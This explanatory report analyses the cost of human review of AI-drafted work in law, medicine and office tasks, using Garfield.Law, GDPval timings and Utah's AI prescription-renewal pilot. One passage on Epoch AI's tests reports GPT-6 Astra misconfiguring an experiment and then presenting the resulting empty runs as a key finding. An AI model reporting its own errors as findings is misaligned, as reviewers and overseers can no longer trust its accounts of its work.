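# The cost of human review of AI work in medicine, structural design and other licensed professions

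## What review costs and when automation with review pays

In medicine, structural engineering, law and other licensed professions, only licensed people may do certain work, and they answer for it if it goes wrong. AI systems now draft a good deal of that work, including prescriptions, building designs and court papers. In most places a licensed person must still sign off on the result, which means approving it and taking responsibility for it. Whether AI makes the work cheaper depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the work, and on what happens when the reviewer misses an error.

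Before suing over an unpaid invoice, a creditor in England sends a formal demand called a letter before action. Herrington Carmichael's *Debt Recovery Up To £100,000 Pricing Guide* (2026) sets a fixed fee of £200 before tax for the letter, about an hour's work at the law firm's rate of £195. The fee covers taking instructions, reading the invoices, searching the insolvency and company registers, and drafting and sending the letter. A second firm's price list, *Transparency costs for CDL* (2026), lists a letter of claim at £75. Garfield.Law, a law firm that recovers small debts through an AI litigation assistant, charged £7.50 for the letter at its launch in May 2025, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

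The official *Solicitors' guideline hourly rates* for 2026, which courts in England and Wales use to assess costs, are £288 to £295 for a solicitor outside London with more than eight years' experience. At that rate, the £7.50 letter fee pays for about a minute and a half of review. It pays for about three minutes from a trainee or paralegal, at £142 an hour. Both figures assume that none of the fee goes on software or insurance. The firm may accept a loss on letters because it also earns fixed costs on claims that go to court. If it doesn't, the fees can pay only for a brief look at every letter or a proper read of a few.

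AI-drafted text costs almost nothing to produce, so it is hardly what the client is paying for. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as production gets cheaper, value moves to verification and to "liability underwriting", the ability to insure an outcome. Clients may be slow to see it this way. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes clients who resist paying by the hour for AI-drafted legal work, even though checking the drafts becomes the largest demand on the lawyer's time.

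### Why a licensed person signs

One reason for human review is that the law requires it. In the American Arbitration Association's August 2025 interview *Garfield Law*, Garfield's founder, the solicitor Philip Young, explains that nobody may conduct litigation in England without being regulated. The American Medical Association, the main doctors' association in the United States, has adopted a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence, as set out in its *Who can be licensed as a physician?*

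Legislatures could remove the legal duty to review AI work. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a US policy group, under which a state would license companies to diagnose and prescribe through AI without a human supervising each case. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa. If such a bill passed, a licensed company would still have to decide how much checking was worth paying for.

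Liability is a better reason for sign-off than the fact that a rule requires it. When the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield, it made named solicitors responsible for all the system's outputs "and for anything that goes wrong". It also requires every firm to carry a minimum level of insurance. In medicine, who pays is less settled. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports on an American Medical Association brief that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and healthcare organisations.

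How carefully people check AI work depends heavily on who bears the loss from an error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to check the result, weighing their own effort against their own losses. If most of the damage from an error falls on the employer, a rational worker may delegate and barely check, leaving the employer worse off than before the AI arrived. Liability gives the person who decides how much to check a reason to care about the errors they miss.

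Clients often cannot judge the work themselves, so they rely on the professional's signature. Young built Garfield with the problems of his brother-in-law, a plumber, in mind. Garfield prompts its users to confirm that the invoice in a draft letter is the right one, and a plumber can do that. But he may not know that a debtor who is an individual must have 30 days to reply.

None of this guarantees that the signer has read anything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a workflow can include a person who sees too little, arrives too late or has no affordable way to check.

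### Full review, sampled review and escalation

Under full review, a professional checks every output before anyone uses it. Utah, for example, lets an AI system issue first prescriptions for acne but requires doctors to review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

Sampled review means checking only a random share of outputs, often after they have gone out. Lawyers already do this when software sorts large collections of documents for a lawsuit: they sample each category before deciding what to hand over. Garfield planned to move towards sampling too. At the launch, Young told Legal Futures that he was checking every document and would switch to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident, which presumably means looking harder at the riskier claims. How far the firm has moved since then is unclear. In the August 2025 interview, he was still reviewing all outputs.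 But Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* describes a later trial for which the system had prepared all the papers, and Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, writes that no lawyer oversaw that preparation.

The remaining arrangement is escalation, where the AI passes a case to a professional instead of deciding it. Firms do this with their own staff. At Herrington Carmichael, a paralegal or trainee handles undisputed invoices, and a solicitor billed at £225 an hour or more takes over once the debtor disputes the debt.

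Escalation is only as good as the system's ability to identify its likely errors. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran six document tasks from financial services through four AI models. When the tool stated no confidence in its answers, reviewers had no basis for skipping any of them and had to check all the output. When the tool had to cite its sources and state a confidence, the share needing review fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1% tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. On summaries of real fund filings, however, the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, so an escalation rule based on it would select cases more or less at random.

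### The cost comparison

A fair comparison sets the whole AI route against the whole human route, up to and including the damage from errors that nobody caught. It needs these quantities, all in minutes of a professional's time or all in money:

- H, the original cost: what a professional needs to do the task without AI.
- G, the cost of generating the AI draft.
- R, the review cost: what a professional needs to check one draft before use.
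- p, the share of drafts that turn out on review to need repair, and F, the cost of repairing one.
- e, the escaped-error rate: the share of outputs that still contain an error when someone uses them.
- L, the loss from one escaped error.

The human route has its own checks, at a cost of R₀, and its own escaped errors, at a rate of e₀. Automation with review pays when

G + R + pF + eL < H + R₀ + e₀L.

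Huang and colleagues count the worker's costs the same way, adding the cost of the AI, the cost of checking its work, and the cost of redoing whatever the check rejects. They assume that rejected work is redone in full, so F equals H.

The terms on the right are easy to forget. Young describes how a junior lawyer's draft goes to a more senior lawyer, then to a partner, and comes out quite different. If the partner would spend ten minutes on the draft whoever wrote it, those ten minutes appear on both sides and cancel. Mistakes cancel in the same way. If human and AI letters go out with the wrong debtor's name equally often, that error is not a reason to reject the AI.

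The left-hand side can also mislead. A reviewer either catches a faulty draft, and the repair adds to pF, or misses it, which adds to eL. A reviewer who skims spends less on both review and repair, and so looks more productive. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a brief that would take ninety minutes by hand. One checks it against the sources, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other likes the look of it and finishes in six. Judged on time alone, the second analyst does better, having so far saved twenty-eight minutes more than the first, but has sent out two wrong figures.

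Whether that was a good trade depends on L, the loss per error, which is usually the hardest term to estimate. Lijo suggests dividing the time saved per task by the extra errors per task, which gives the loss per error above which the AI is no longer worth using. If a tool saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, the break-even loss is 18 / 0.03, or 600 minutes per error. Someone who knows that a wrong figure takes a day and a half of work to correct can see that L is above this threshold without estimating it more precisely.

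### The ceiling on speed

If a professional reviews every output, the time per task is G + R + pF, where G is the time the model takes to produce the output, R is the time to review it, p is the chance that it fails review, and F is the time to deal with a failure. This total can never be less than R, so the work can go at most H/R times faster than before, where H is the time the professional takes to do the task without AI. A better model lowers p and a quicker one lowers G, but neither raises this limit. The inverse of the limit, R/H, is the review ratio. At a ratio of 0.25, reviewing a task takes a quarter as long as doing it, and the work can go at most four times faster. On one set of office tasks, experts needed 109 minutes to review what took 404 minutes to do, so the limit there is a speedup of about 3.7 times.

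If human work would also have been reviewed, the baseline should include that review time. A 60-minute task with a 20-minute check takes 80 minutes, so an AI version that needs the same check can be at most four times faster. The limit would be three times if the baseline left out the review of the human work.

Both Lijo and Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, compare limits of this kind to Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. If a share f of a computation can run on many processors at once and the rest must run in sequence, N processors give a speedup of 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N). As N grows, the speedup approaches 1 / (1 − f). If a tenth of the job must run in sequence, no number of processors can make it more than ten times faster. Review limits the speedup from AI in the same way. But Amdahl's sequential part was always in the job, whereas the review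 of an AI draft may be new work. The review ratio can therefore exceed 1, in which case the AI makes the task slower.

If a professional reviews a sample of one output in ten, the average review cost per output falls to a tenth and the limit rises tenfold. The other nine go out with whatever errors they contain, and eL includes the cost of those errors.

### A 60-minute task

An invented example shows the trade-off between review time and escaped errors. A professional takes 60 minutes to do a task, including checks, and 2 in 100 results contain an error that escapes. An AI takes one minute to draft the same work. Ten drafts in 100 are faulty, and each faulty draft takes 50 minutes to fix. A 5-minute review catches six of the ten, a 20-minute review catches eight, and a 50-minute review catches all of them. The table's last two columns add the expected loss from escaped errors, first at one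 hour per error and then at 60 hours.

| Route | Review ratio | Ceiling | Minutes per task | Escaped errors per 100 | Total minutes if an error costs 1 hour | Total minutes if an error costs 60 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | – | – | 60 | 2 | 61.2 | 132 |
| AI, 5-minute review | 0.08 | 12× | 9 | 4 | 11.4 | 153 |
| AI, 20-minute review | 0.33 | 3× | 25 | 2 | 26.2 | 97 |
| AI, 50-minute review | 0.83 | 1.2× | 56 | 0 | 56 | 56 |

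When each error loses little time, the quick review is clearly the better way to use AI, and the 50-minute review is hardly worth doing. When each error loses sixty hours, the 50-minute review is clearly the best choice because it is more accurate, even though it saves little time on the task itself. The quick review is then worse than using no AI. It saves 51 minutes a task compared with the human route but lets through two more errors per hundred tasks, so it stops saving time overall once each error loses more than 2,550 minutes, or about 42 hours.

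Something like this reversal occurred in a real experiment. Lijo reworks published results for consultants on a task chosen because GPT-4, a model from 2023, handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got 84.5% of answers right, while those with GPT-4 and some training in its use took 26.2 minutes and got 60% right. The AI therefore saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to catch and undo. Few clients would believe that errors in a consultant's advice can be fixed that quickly.

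### Why some work is cheap to check

The length of a review, which the example takes as given, depends heavily on the task in practice. A computer can check some answers, for instance by running code against test cases or checking a mathematical proof line by line. Liang notes that the human effort of verification then need not grow with the amount of output. Parts of legal work can also be checked automatically. A small claim has a limit of £10,000 and a deadline, and Garfield handles both with ordinary program code rather than a language model.

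Other answers are judgements, and to check one the reviewer may have to gather the same facts again. Ahuja concludes that AI is worth using even at full review for jobs where a check is quick, such as copying fields out of a document, but not where checking takes nearly as much work as deciding. This conclusion is a plausible argument more than a finding, because Ahuja measured how much output needs a check, not how many minutes a human check takes. Obvious errors take little effort to catch, as Huang and colleagues observe, but deeper checking means recomputing the result independently or calling in another expert. In the extreme case, the reviewer does the whole task again and R reaches H.

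A single debt claim can raise both questions that software can check and questions that need human judgment. Garfield's first trial concerned £7,000 in unpaid fees, and software could instantly confirm that the sum was under the limit. But the parties disputed whether an oral agreement existed and what its terms were, and settling that took a judge, a human barrister and a three-hour hearing.

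## Review time measured on office work in 44 occupations

The averages of 404 minutes to do an office task and 109 minutes to review it come from GDPval, a set of work tasks that OpenAI published in September 2025. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, mainly wanted to know how close AI models had come to matching experienced professionals. They hired professionals to grade the models' work, and software recorded how long the grading took. These times give a review ratio for a wide range of office work.

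### Tasks and graders

The researchers took the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of US GDP and chose the mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total pay in each. The 44 chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. They include licensed ones, such as social workers and real estate brokers, but much of the work is open to people without a licence, such as concierges and shipping clerks.

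Professionals with at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, wrote up tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished product that an expert made in response, such as a spreadsheet or a design file. At least three other people reviewed each task. OpenAI released 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five for each occupation, and the timings come from these 220.

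Other experts in the same occupation graded the models' work. They received the request, the files and two or more unlabelled products, then ranked the products and had to justify their ranking in detail. A model's win rate is how often the graders preferred its product to the human expert's. The grading was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok, a rival model, occasionally referred to itself by name.

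The experts who submitted the tasks estimated how long each one takes in real life, and others in the occupation checked and corrected the estimates. The review time is the measured average that graders spent on a task the first time they graded it. At median US wages, the 404 minutes of work come to $361 and the 109 minutes of review to $86. The review ratio is therefore 27% in time and 24% in money.

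The 27% is less precise than it looks. In their summary statistics for the same 220 tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues give a mean completion time of 9.49 hours (569 minutes), which would make the ratio 19%.

### Try once, then do it yourself

Suppose an expert asks a model for a draft and reviews it. If the draft is good enough, the expert uses it. If not, the expert throws it away and does the whole task by hand. With G for the time the model takes, R for review, H for the original task and w for the win rate, the expected time is

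G + R + (1 − w)H.

GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, took about 4.5 minutes per task and won 39% of its comparisons. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times faster than working without AI. It is also 1.18 times cheaper. If nobody reviewed the drafts, GPT-5 would be 90 times faster. OpenAI presumably relied on a comparison of this sort when it announced, in a line Lijo quotes, that models could be "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper" than experts.

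Trying the model takes the expert 113.5 minutes every time and saves 404 minutes with probability w, the model's win rate. It therefore saves time on average only if w is above 113.5 / 404, or about 28%. With a win rate of 100%, the expert would still spend the 113.5 minutes, so the work would be about 3.6 times faster.

The table gives the published results for four OpenAI models, with the minutes per task worked out from them.

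| Model | Win rate | Speedup without review | Minutes per task, one try | Speedup, one try | Speedup, unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 464 | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 398 | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 373 | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 360 | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o produced drafts the fastest of the four models, but it slowed the experts down by an hour per task. Asking it for more drafts added to the delay, because each one took more time to review than it saved on average. o4-mini was just above the 28% threshold and saved six minutes on a job that takes most of a working day.

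The last column is for an expert who keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, which takes (G + R)/w minutes on average. Patwardhan and colleagues think this underestimates the models, since a real expert would improve the request after each failure and get quicker at reviewing. That is fair, but the calculation also assumes that every new draft has the same chance of success. Some tasks may be beyond the model, and an expert could keep asking for new drafts of those without ever getting one that is good enough.

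Using averages for a single try has a similar problem. Win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer, so the tasks that experts had to redo were disproportionately long. Suppose half the tasks take 120 minutes and half take 688, and GPT-5 wins 50% of the short ones and 28% of the long ones. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but the expert spends an average of 278 minutes per task redoing failures instead of 246, and the speedup falls from 1.12 to 1.03.

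### Grading time and sign-off

Signing off on a draft could well take less than the 109 minutes measured for grading. The graders read at least two products and wrote out their reasons, while a professional who signs off reads one and may write nothing. The graders were also new to each task, whereas a lawyer who asked for a draft already knows the client and has probably seen the file.

Reviewing AI work in a licensed profession could also take longer than the grading did. The graders had a human expert's version beside the model's, so they would often notice a wrong figure because the two versions differed. Someone reviewing an AI draft at work has no second version to compare it with. An engineer also has more reason to check carefully than a grader, because an engineer who approves a faulty beam may lose their licence.

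It is hard to tell which of these effects is larger, and the result depends heavily on the answer. GPT-5's speedup would be 1.32 if review took half as long, but 0.86 if it took twice as long, in which case experts would work faster without the model.

Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the time spent checking the human expert's work, though they note that such checks are common. If all human work got the same 109-minute check, including the work that experts redo after a failed draft, the human route would take 513 minutes and the GPT-5 route about 426, a speedup of 1.2.

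The formula also leaves out the time spent writing the request. GDPval's requests are unusually complete. When the researchers cut them to 42% of their length, dropping details such as where in the files to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. In an office, someone has to supply those details, and a colleague who has worked on the project for a year needs fewer of them than a model does.

### What happens to a rejected draft

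The formula overstates the expert's time most for drafts that lose. An expert who finds two wrong numbers in a spreadsheet will normally correct them, but the formula counts 404 minutes for making a new spreadsheet.

In October 2026 Lijo replaced this assumption with a range. If a repair takes as long as a full redo, GPT-5's speedup is 1.12, the figure OpenAI published. If repairs take no time, each task takes 113.5 minutes and the speedup is 3.56. The true figure for this way of working should lie between these, so OpenAI's estimate is the lowest in the range. If a repair took a quarter as long as a full redo, the speedup would be about 2.3.

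One can't calculate much more than Lijo's range from the published times, because the GDPval researchers didn't time any repairs. The range also depends on the 109-minute review time, so a slower review would put the true figure below 1.12.

The researchers asked other experts to rate a set of GPT-5 drafts that had lost to the human version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". In another 23%, the expert considered the model's draft better than the human's. The remaining ratings, roughly 48%, were for drafts that were usable but weaker than the human's.

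This matters because a person signing off on work has to decide whether it is fit to use, not whether they would have done it better themselves. If experts rejected only the unfit drafts, they would redo at most 0.61 × 0.29, or about 18%, of everything GPT-5 produced. A task would then take 185 minutes, 2.2 times faster than doing it by hand. For work that only has to be good enough, 2.2 is a more realistic estimate of the speedup than 1.12.

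Winning a comparison doesn't prove that the work was fit to use, because some graders may well have preferred a well-formatted document to a correct one. Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had the best overall result in the study, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. It did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy.

### Errors that get through

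The formula assumes that the expert recognises every bad draft and uses every good one. The grading data suggest that real review is less reliable, since two experts who compared the same pair of products agreed only 71% of the time. Some of that disagreement reflects taste, because the graders also judged style. But a professional who rejects a good draft wastes 404 minutes, and one who accepts a bad draft sends an error to the client. GDPval doesn't count errors that reach clients, so its speedups account only for time.

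The rarest errors could easily matter most. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts, or at most about 2% of all its drafts, as catastrophic because of errors such as a wrong diagnosis, a recommendation to commit fraud or advice that would injure someone. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the cost of such mistakes.

A rough calculation shows how much this omission could matter. If reviewers miss one in ten of the catastrophic drafts and human experts never produce any, about 2 in every 1,000 finished tasks do serious harm. GPT-5 saves 44 minutes per task under the original formula, so it is worth using only if the harm in each of these cases is equivalent to losing less than about 400 hours of work. A botched marketing plan might do less harm than that, but a wrong diagnosis can do far more. Human experts do make catastrophic mistakes, and a fair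 comparison would subtract theirs, but the researchers did not have the human work rated this way.

### Newer models

All of these win rates are from 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since. According to *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the human experts on GDPval by early 2026. In later GDPval results, the best model won or tied about 74% of its comparisons. Ties count here because a draft as good as an expert's own is surely good enough to use.

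The next table applies the formula to these rates, keeping GPT-5's generation time at 4.5 minutes. It also shows the results if review takes half or twice as long as the grading did.

| Share of drafts accepted | Speedup, 55-minute review | Speedup, 109-minute review | Speedup, 218-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5) | 1.32× | 1.12× | 0.86× |
| 50% | 1.55× | 1.28× | 0.95× |
| 74% | 2.46× | 1.85× | 1.23× |
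| 100% | 6.8× | 3.6× | 1.8× |

At a 74% win rate, a task takes about 218 minutes, half of which is review. Halving the review time would save slightly more than halving the number of failures, so a new measurement of review time would now be more useful than another measurement of win rate. Lijo's re-analysis, a year after the original study, still uses the 109-minute figure for review.

The same calculation is harder for the models of late 2026. OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of the benchmark, which rates models on the Elo scale used in chess. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means that a grader would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. But the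 formula uses the share of drafts that match a human expert's, which can't be calculated from an Elo gap between two models.

The 4.5-minute figure may also be out of date. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's model of November 2026, averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a different set of tests. If a GDPval task took that long, even a perfect model would make the work only 2.6 times faster in elapsed time. This overstates the problem, because the expert can do something else while the model works. The $26.54 is still less than a third of the $86 cost of the review.

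Models also do worse on less tidy work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges find an AI's work on real freelance projects at least as good as a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best system at the index's launch. If a professional redoes every failure by hand, trying the AI first at that success rate saves time only if generating and reviewing a draft take less than 15.8% of the time the project would take by hand. At GDPval's review ratio of 27%, the professional would lose time.

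Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. This figure is an average over the requirements within each task, not a win rate, and Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of the outputs if a person had submitted it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the employee standard.

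If every draft needs work, the AI still saves time under GDPval's figures as long as the average repair takes less than about 290 minutes, or 72% of the time the original task takes. Many repairs will be far quicker than that, but others won't be. In the earlier Epoch essay, a researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments on a draft article, over two rounds, and then decided it would be easier to rewrite the piece from scratch. That is the worst case in the formula, where the expert spends time on the reviews and then does the whole task as well.

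Some of the faults would also have been slow to find. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models under test too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reviewer could not find this mistake from the write-up alone and would have to check how the experiment was set up.

Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, from its tests because the AI had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A person who has the data can also check a basic chart in a minute or two.

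## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

A doctor can also check many prescription renewals in a minute or two each, because the patient already takes the drug and another clinician has chosen the dose. Renewals make up roughly 80% of all medication activity, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), so even a small saving on each would add up. In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI system authorise renewals, in a pilot run by the company Doctronic. Doctors began by reviewing every decision and are due to review fewer as evidence of safety builds up.

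### What the AI may renew

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. Doctronic's system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has prescribed the drug before. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The list of about 190 permitted drugs includes contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes injectables and short courses of antibiotics.

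To request a renewal, a patient opens an account, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name on the label to the patient and reads the drug and dose. It then looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If the dose has changed, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.

Otherwise the AI asks the patient why they take the drug, whether it is working, what side effects they have noticed, what else they take, whether they have had any new illnesses, and whether they have had the right laboratory tests. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either sends the renewal to the pharmacy or refers the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

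Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the price of a renewal as $4, but Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026), a web page updated in July, describes renewals as "currently free". A video visit with a Doctronic doctor costs $39.

### Who is liable

Doctronic is responsible for running the pilot safely, and patients keep every legal right to sue if it harms them. The state, however, gives up its power to discipline anyone for letting the AI authorise renewals. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreement, this protection also covers the clinician named on the prescription, as long as that clinician relies on the AI and has no direct contact with the patient. Once full review ends, a renewal can carry the name of a doctor who has never read it and whose licence is not at risk.

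In a May 2026 policy memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) objected to a clause in Doctronic's terms of service stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Another clause capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would nearly always be $200. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the state's medical board, lists updated terms among the changes to the pilot.

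Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers the AI, but no one knows how a claim would turn out. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello explains that courts have not settled the matter, mostly because no one has brought them a case.

### The three phases of review

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreement reduces review in three phases:

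- In phase one, physicians review every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
- In phase two, physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but afterwards.
- In phase three, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases every quarter.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a review of a 10% sample. That doesn't match the agreement, and the figure probably belongs to phase three. The state can amend the plan in writing, so phase two could have changed since the agreement, but in April 2026 the state still described it as a stage in which clinicians review prescriptions soon after they are issued.

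Accounts also differ on what the 250 refers to. The agreement specifies 250 patients in all, while Nonalgorithmic describes 250 requests in each group of medicines. The drug list has at least nine groups, such as cardiovascular drugs and women's health, so counting by group would mean at least 2,250 reviews before phase one ended for all of them. This would explain why the phase lasted so long.

Phase one is the last publicly confirmed phase. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that doctors were reviewing all orders and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. Fierce Healthcare still placed the pilot in phase one about seven months after its launch. It is unclear whether the pilot had moved past phase one by December, although the state expects pilot companies to publish their current phase every quarter, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence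 Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. The original 12-month term ended in October 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year, which the state has presumably granted, since Nonalgorithmic described the service as still open in mid-November.

### The first results

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the remaining 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. Either the first or the second physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

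Out of 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72. The first physician accepted about 66 of these, and the second accepted about four more. Neither physician would have renewed the last two on the information available.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since started an independent evaluation. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. If there were 100 recommended renewals, an observed rate of 97% would be compatible with a true rate from about 92% to 99%. With 1,000, the range would be 96% to 98%.

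The 97% agreement rate is also somewhat inflated, because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, which could raise the rate but never lower it. The second physicians objected to about a third of these cases, while the first physicians had objected to about 9% of all cases. If the first physicians' objections had been random, the two rates would have been about the same. Some of the difference may be because the second physicians knew that a colleague had already objected, but it suggests that the first physicians had often noticed a real gap.

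The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, but the office thought typical users were unlikely to come to harm.

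Physicians agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the other 31% overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. The state is in less of a hurry to make that change and welcomed overcaution in a new system.

The AI's share of the work looks much smaller in later figures. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or under 26%, according to company data that journalists obtained and Nonalgorithmic relays. The most likely explanation for the gap between 26% and 72% is that many requests never reached a recommendation, because the patient gave up, failed the identity check or wanted a drug that is not on the list. If so, the 72% covers only requests that reached a decision.

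### What 100 requests cost

Measured times for prescription renewals are hard to find. Doctronic's proposal to the state cites an American Medical Association article on how physicians can save two hours a day by writing prescriptions for a year at a time, but that figure is a daily total, not a time per renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges in its memo that national data on how closely clinicians review each renewal are limited.

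The calculation below therefore uses assumed times. A physician costs $150 an hour, or $2.50 a minute. A routine renewal takes the physician three minutes without AI, and reviewing one that the AI recommends takes two. An escalated case takes ten minutes with or without AI. The split between 72 recommended renewals and 28 escalations comes from the pilot.

| Arrangement | Minutes on 72 routine renewals | Minutes on 28 escalated cases | Total minutes | Physician cost |
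|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 216 | 280 | 496 | $1,240 |
| AI, full review | 144 | 280 | 424 | $1,060 |
| AI, 10% sample | 14 | 280 | 294 | $736 |
| AI, no review of renewals | 0 | 280 | 280 | $700 |

Full review saves 15% of the physician's time, and reviewing a 10% sample saves 41%. Reviewing even fewer routine renewals would save little more, because escalated cases already take up 95% of the physician's time under a 10% sample, compared with 66% under full review. Escalated cases would still take up 80% of the time under a 10% sample if each took two minutes instead of the assumed ten.

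Moving from phase one to phase two saves no physician time, because physicians still review every decision. Patients get their medicine sooner, but a mistake can reach them before anyone notices it.

Once physicians review only a sample of the renewals, the largest remaining saving would come from avoiding unnecessary escalations. If the AI could approve the nine or so cases that physicians thought it was overly cautious to escalate, the total would fall from 294 minutes to about 209. But those nine are difficult to pick out, and a system that escalates less readily will probably also approve some of the 19 cases that did need a physician.

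The three-minute figure for an ordinary renewal may well be too high. The memo describes clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of requests and pays limited attention to recent test results or changes in the patient's condition. If each renewal takes one minute, a two-minute review of the AI's recommendation takes twice as long, for a review ratio of 2. The AI may still produce a better decision, since it asks every patient about side effects, but under full review it would not save clinician time.

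A Utah pharmacist can already dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. The AI saves no physician time on requests that a pharmacist would have handled this way.

At $4 each, 100 requests bring in $400, which doesn't cover the cost of the physician's time in any row of the table. Doctronic could make up the difference from its video visits. If all 28 escalated patients paid $39 for a visit, it would collect $1,092, more than twice the renewal fees. The margin is also thin in the state's acne pilot, which has full review. Nolla Health, the company behind that pilot, charges from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*), which pays for about two minutes of a doctor's time at $150 an hour.

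### How many clean cases are enough

Doctronic may stop full review after it has handled a set number of cases safely. A statistical rule called the rule of three can be used to estimate how high the failure rate could still be after a run of cases without a failure.

Suppose each renewal has the same chance p of a failure, independently of the others. The chance that n renewals in a row contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run is unlikely. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

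(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 250 cases without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/250, or 1.2%. After 1,000 it is probably below 0.3%, and after the 1,250 cases of both phases, below 0.24%. A single failure in 1,000 cases would raise the upper limit from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

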